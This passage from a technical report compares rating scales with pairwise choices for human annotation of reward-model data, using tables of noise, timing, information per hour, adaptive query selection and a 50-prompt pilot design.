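| Relative time × relative noise | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of ratings needed | 25 | 25 |
| Choices needed | 25 | 39 |
| Total time, rating | 11 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total time, choosing | 8 minutes | 135 minutes |

For short responses, pairwise comparisons yield more reliable information per hour because choosing between two responses is faster and somewhat less noisy than scoring both. For long responses, ratings yield more because choosing is barely faster and no less noisy.

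The Mechanical Turk experiments allow a rough estimate of the relative noise in real judgments. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, give a formula that links noise to the share of random pairs that people put in the right order. If true qualities follow a normal distribution, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(d / noise) / π

where d is the standard deviation of the true differences. For circle areas, workers were right in 94% of direct choices, so d was 5.2 times the noise. Choices computed from their scores were right 83% of the time, so d was only 1.7 times the noise. The relative noise is therefore (1.7 / 5.2)², or about 0.10. The table applies the same steps to the 2015 figures from Shah and colleagues for all five tasks with correct answers.

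| Task | Relative noise | Relative time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Piano notes | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Ages | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| City distances | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

All five products are below 0.64, so choosing would give more information per hour about a close pair in every task. The noise estimates for ages, spelling and distances are based on accuracy differences small enough to be due to chance. Even if the relative noise were 1, the time savings would keep all five products below 0.64.

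Taglines had no correct order, but annotators disagreed about as much in one format as in the other, which suggests a relative noise of about 1. The product is then about 0.73, which slightly favours ratings.

### Why low agreement can still be informative

When two responses are nearly equal, annotators agree little, and it is tempting to conclude that their choices are worthless. Under this model, a choice says most about the size of the difference in exactly these cases:

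| True difference | Annotators who pick the better response | Two annotators agree | Information per choice, relative to an equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5c | 69% | 57% | 91% |
| 1c | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| 2c | 98% | 96% | 21% |
| 3c | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2% |

When two items are nearly equal, widening the gap between them by 0.1c moves the expected vote by about four percentage points. At a gap of 2c, the same change moves it by only half a point, so it is hard to tell a clear win from an overwhelming one by looking at the votes.

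A precise estimate of a small gap between two responses can still leave it unclear which one is better. A gap of 0.1c is so close to zero that confirming its direction takes hundreds of votes. Training a reward model doesn't require a settled winner for every pair, because the model learns from many pairs at once.

Low agreement can also mean that c is large, for instance because annotators are skimming. Their choices then carry little information, whatever the true difference. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by including a few pairs with an obvious winner, since careful annotators will agree on those even if they disagree on close pairs.

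Noise also varies between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people, who picked which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. Information grows with the square of this sensitivity, so when the two bars were almost equally close to the target, one person's choice gave up to 36 times as much information as another's.

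Choices took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The extra time for close pairs is small compared with the fivefold loss of information at a gap of 2c. It is unknown whether long responses show the same pattern, because reading would make up much more of the time.

### When both responses score 5

The calculation so far has treated ratings as unrounded, but annotators often give two strong responses the same rating of 5. Suppose an annotator gives a 5 to any response whose quality seems to be above 4.5.

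For strong responses, the score is effectively a choice between "5" and "less than 5", so the same formula gives the information that remains. The table assumes two nearly equal responses and ignores scores of 3 and below. It shows information relative to two unrounded ratings, and the last column assumes that people choose by scoring both responses in their heads.

| Distance of both responses above the cut-off | Both get a 5 | Information in the two ratings | Information in one choice |
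|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 64% | 64% |
| 1s | 71% | 44% | 64% |
| 2s | 96% | 13% | 64% |
| 3s | 99.7% | 1.5% | 64% |

At a distance of 2s, one choice gives about five times as much information as two ratings, even though choices are no less noisy. To make up for this, ratings would have to be five times as fast, which is impossible when annotators have to read both responses either way. Rounding loses far less information in the middle of the scale. When s is 0.7, rounding to whole points loses about 15% there.

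Choices also discard information about the size of the difference between two items, but annotators can report some of it. With the best cut-offs between options, a plain choice keeps 64% of the information an annotator senses, adding a tie option raises this to 81%, and using six options, as in HelpSteer2, raises it to 94%. These are upper limits because annotators differ in what they call "much better", but recording the strength of a preference could recover most of what a plain choice loses.

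### What the formula leaves out

The variance of 2s² applies only if one annotator rates both responses. If different annotators rate them, differences in leniency add to the error. If s is 0.7 and leniency varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance rises from 0.98 to 1.48, so the project needs about 50% more ratings for the same precision.

The formula also covers only two responses. In a larger set, each rating counts towards many pairs, but choices also provide evidence about other pairs. For example, preferring A to C and C to B suggests that A is better than B. The table shows how many choices are needed to match the reliability of a 20-person panel's ratings, assuming that all the responses are close in quality, annotators compare every pair equally often, and people choose by scoring both responses in their heads.

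| Responses to the prompt | Possible pairs | Ratings by 20 people | Choices needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 | 6 | 80 | 94 |
| 10 | 45 | 200 | 283 |

The number of choices per rating rises from 0.79 for two responses towards 1.57 for a large set. Reusing ratings therefore at most doubles their advantage, even though the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ratings. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), each choice was quick, but choosing took the longest overall because participants had to compare every pair. Comparing a well-chosen subset of pairs would have taken about as long as giving star ratings. Participants also clearly preferred the rankings that came from their own choices.

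Ratings have a larger advantage over pairwise comparisons when quality varies widely, because many pairs then have an obvious winner and comparing them adds little information. This helps explain why nine experts rating paintings could match five experts comparing them in pairs, while taking about an eighth of the time.

Annotators can rate several attributes after one reading, but they can also make a separate choice for each attribute after one reading, as the painting experts did. Needing to measure several attributes is therefore a reason to prefer ratings over a single overall choice, but not over a choice for each attribute.

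### The earlier experiments side by side

Relative time in this table is the time to make one choice divided by the time to rate both items. Agreement figures for ratings use induced preferences, except those for the legal drafts.

| Material | Relative time | Agreement, choices and ratings | What people judged | Can one compare the two agreement figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines (Shah and colleagues) | 0.73 | 56% and 58% | Originality, clarity and relevance | Yes |
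| Chinese paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.63 | Alpha 0.373 and 0.309 | Five aesthetic qualities | Mostly, but the rating scale forced more ties |
| Paintings (Bethi and colleagues) | 0.20 | 52% and 72% | Beauty and liking | No, the analysis dropped equal ratings |
| Translations, Chinese to English (Song and colleagues) | 0.40 | Alpha 0.238 and 0.218 | Which of two similar translations is better | Yes, with error penalties as ratings |
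| Legal drafts (*JudgmentBench*) | 0.20 | Alpha 0.133 and reliability 0.442 | Quality of drafts written at three intended levels | No, different statistics and different drafts |
| Chatbot responses (HelpSteer2) | Not measured | Weighted kappa 0.489 and 0.389 | Preference and helpfulness | Roughly, but annotators rated before choosing |
| Chatbot responses (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Not measured | Weighted kappa 0.40 and 0.38 | Overall quality, loosely defined | Yes |

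Agreement figures from different rows are not comparable because the statistics, the number of options and the difficulty of the pairs all differ. The relative times also depend on the type of rating, since rubric scoring and error marking take much longer than a quick overall score.

When the relative time is below 0.64, choosing gives more information per hour about a close pair, even if choosing is as noisy as scoring twice. The translations and legal drafts are well below this threshold, and the Chinese paintings are almost exactly on it. For the legal drafts, "information" includes whatever attorneys inferred from length. Neither chatbot study in the table timed the two formats, so the formula can't be used to determine which format was better in those studies.

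Image captions are left out because the sample was small, but they show why relative time needs a clear unit, either per judgment or per caption. Minni and colleagues found no significant difference between the time to rate one caption, about 10 seconds, and the time to compare two. Comparing a pair therefore took roughly half as long as rating both captions.

### Choosing queries by information per second

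A project can choose between ratings and comparisons one question at a time. It can estimate how much information each possible question would provide, divide by how long an answer takes, and ask the question with the most information per hour.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, did this for a program that learns whether words have positive or negative connotations. They timed people recruited online on picking the most positive word from a list and labelling it, and on ranking a whole list and marking where the positive words end. They then simulated the learning, using simulated annotators whose answers were based on recorded word scores. The total times below are their time per question multiplied by their number of questions.

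| Question | Time per answer | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling but saved only about 42% of the time, slightly less than picking one word saved. Counting questions alone would have greatly overstated ranking's advantage. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report a saving of more than 57% when the program selects questions by information per second.

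The question format that yields the most information per hour depends on how long each format takes to answer in a given interface. With the measured times, ranking ten words had the highest predicted rate. When the team changed the assumed times, choosing between two words did. Words take less time to read than chatbot responses, so neither result establishes how many responses an annotator should rank at once.

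Goldberger and Rudi combine thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with choices to find the best few items in a large pool. After each answer, the algorithm updates its quality estimates and selects the next rating or choice to collect, based on which would most reduce the expected loss from selecting the wrong items, per unit of cost. Ratings also show how good the items are on average, but the algorithm doesn't count this towards a rating's value because it doesn't help to select the best ones.

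In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations with 10 to 160 items, simulated raters were right in 75% of ratings and 85% of choices. A choice cost two or three times as much as a rating, and the budget was equal to four ratings per item. In the case they describe in detail, the algorithm spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually moved to choices between items near the cut-off. Mahmoudpour and colleagues also had observers rate light fields first, then compare the ones with equal scores.

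Ratings alone led to losses 1.3 to 15.9 times as large as using both formats. Choices alone did about as well as using both when they cost twice as much as ratings, but did worse when they cost three times as much. A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and choices for the second, was worse than the adaptive method in 22 of 24 settings, by at most 29%. A team without adaptive software could therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed schedule.

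These simulations involved no human annotators, and the method depends on knowing how accurate annotators would be. When the algorithm was set to accuracies of 75% for ratings and 85% for choices, but the true values were 85% and 90%, its losses with 160 items were 74% higher than with the correct settings. Annotators also usually receive work in batches, and splitting the budget into only four rounds raised losses by 31% to 145%.

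A project can select annotators as well as questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that give each annotator a consistency parameter and then choose the most informative combination of comparison pair and annotator. These methods rely on approximations that researchers have not fully tested for reward models based on deep networks. They could also favour annotators who agree with the model's current estimates of quality over those with a consistent minority view.

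### A pilot on 50 prompts

A small pilot can replace most of the assumptions above with measurements. Shah and colleagues advised measuring noise on items with known values, but repeated judgments can also measure it when there are no correct answers.

1. Pick 50 prompts, each with two responses as strong as those in the main project. Add about ten pairs with an obvious winner to catch careless work, and leave these out of the calculations below.
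2. Recruit four annotators. Two of them rate both responses for the first 25 prompts and choose between them for the other 25, and the other two do the reverse. Each pair then has two sets of ratings and two choices, and nobody uses both formats on the same pair. Half of the annotators in each format should start with ratings and half with choices, and the order of the responses should be random.
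3. Record the time for every judgment, including reading. He and colleagues logged interactions automatically at no extra cost in annotator time. Their median time per choice was 15% to 18% below the mean, so a budget based on the median would have been too low.
4. After at least a week, have each annotator repeat about 20 judgments in the same format. This helps separate inconsistency, which calls for more labels, from different standards, which may call for clearer guidelines.
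5. For ratings, subtract one response's score from the other's and correlate these gaps between the two annotators. For choices, code A as 1 and B as −1 and correlate those. The ratings already include any loss from rounding, so no separate correction is necessary.

The correlation, ρ, is the reliability of one annotator. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 requires 4(1 − ρ)/ρ annotators per pair. Suppose the rating gaps correlate at 0.50 and annotators agree on 70% of choices. That agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 if each response wins half the time. Rating both responses takes 130 seconds, and choosing between them takes 100 seconds.

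| | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one annotator | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Annotators needed for 0.80 | 4 | 6 |
| Time per pair for the panel | 520 s | 600 s |
| Time for 10,000 pairs | 1,444 hours | 1,667 hours |

Ratings take less total time here, even though a single choice is faster than a single rating. If a choice took 80 seconds instead of 100, the panel would need 480 seconds per pair, which is less than ratings need.

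The pilot measures time much more precisely than reliability. With 50 pairs, an observed agreement of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 83%. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 25 annotators per pair if the true agreement is 57%, and about two if it is 83%. The 13% cost difference in the example is therefore far too small to decide between the formats. Using 200 prompts would halve the interval. A team should do this before committing thousands of hours to the format that looks slightly cheaper.
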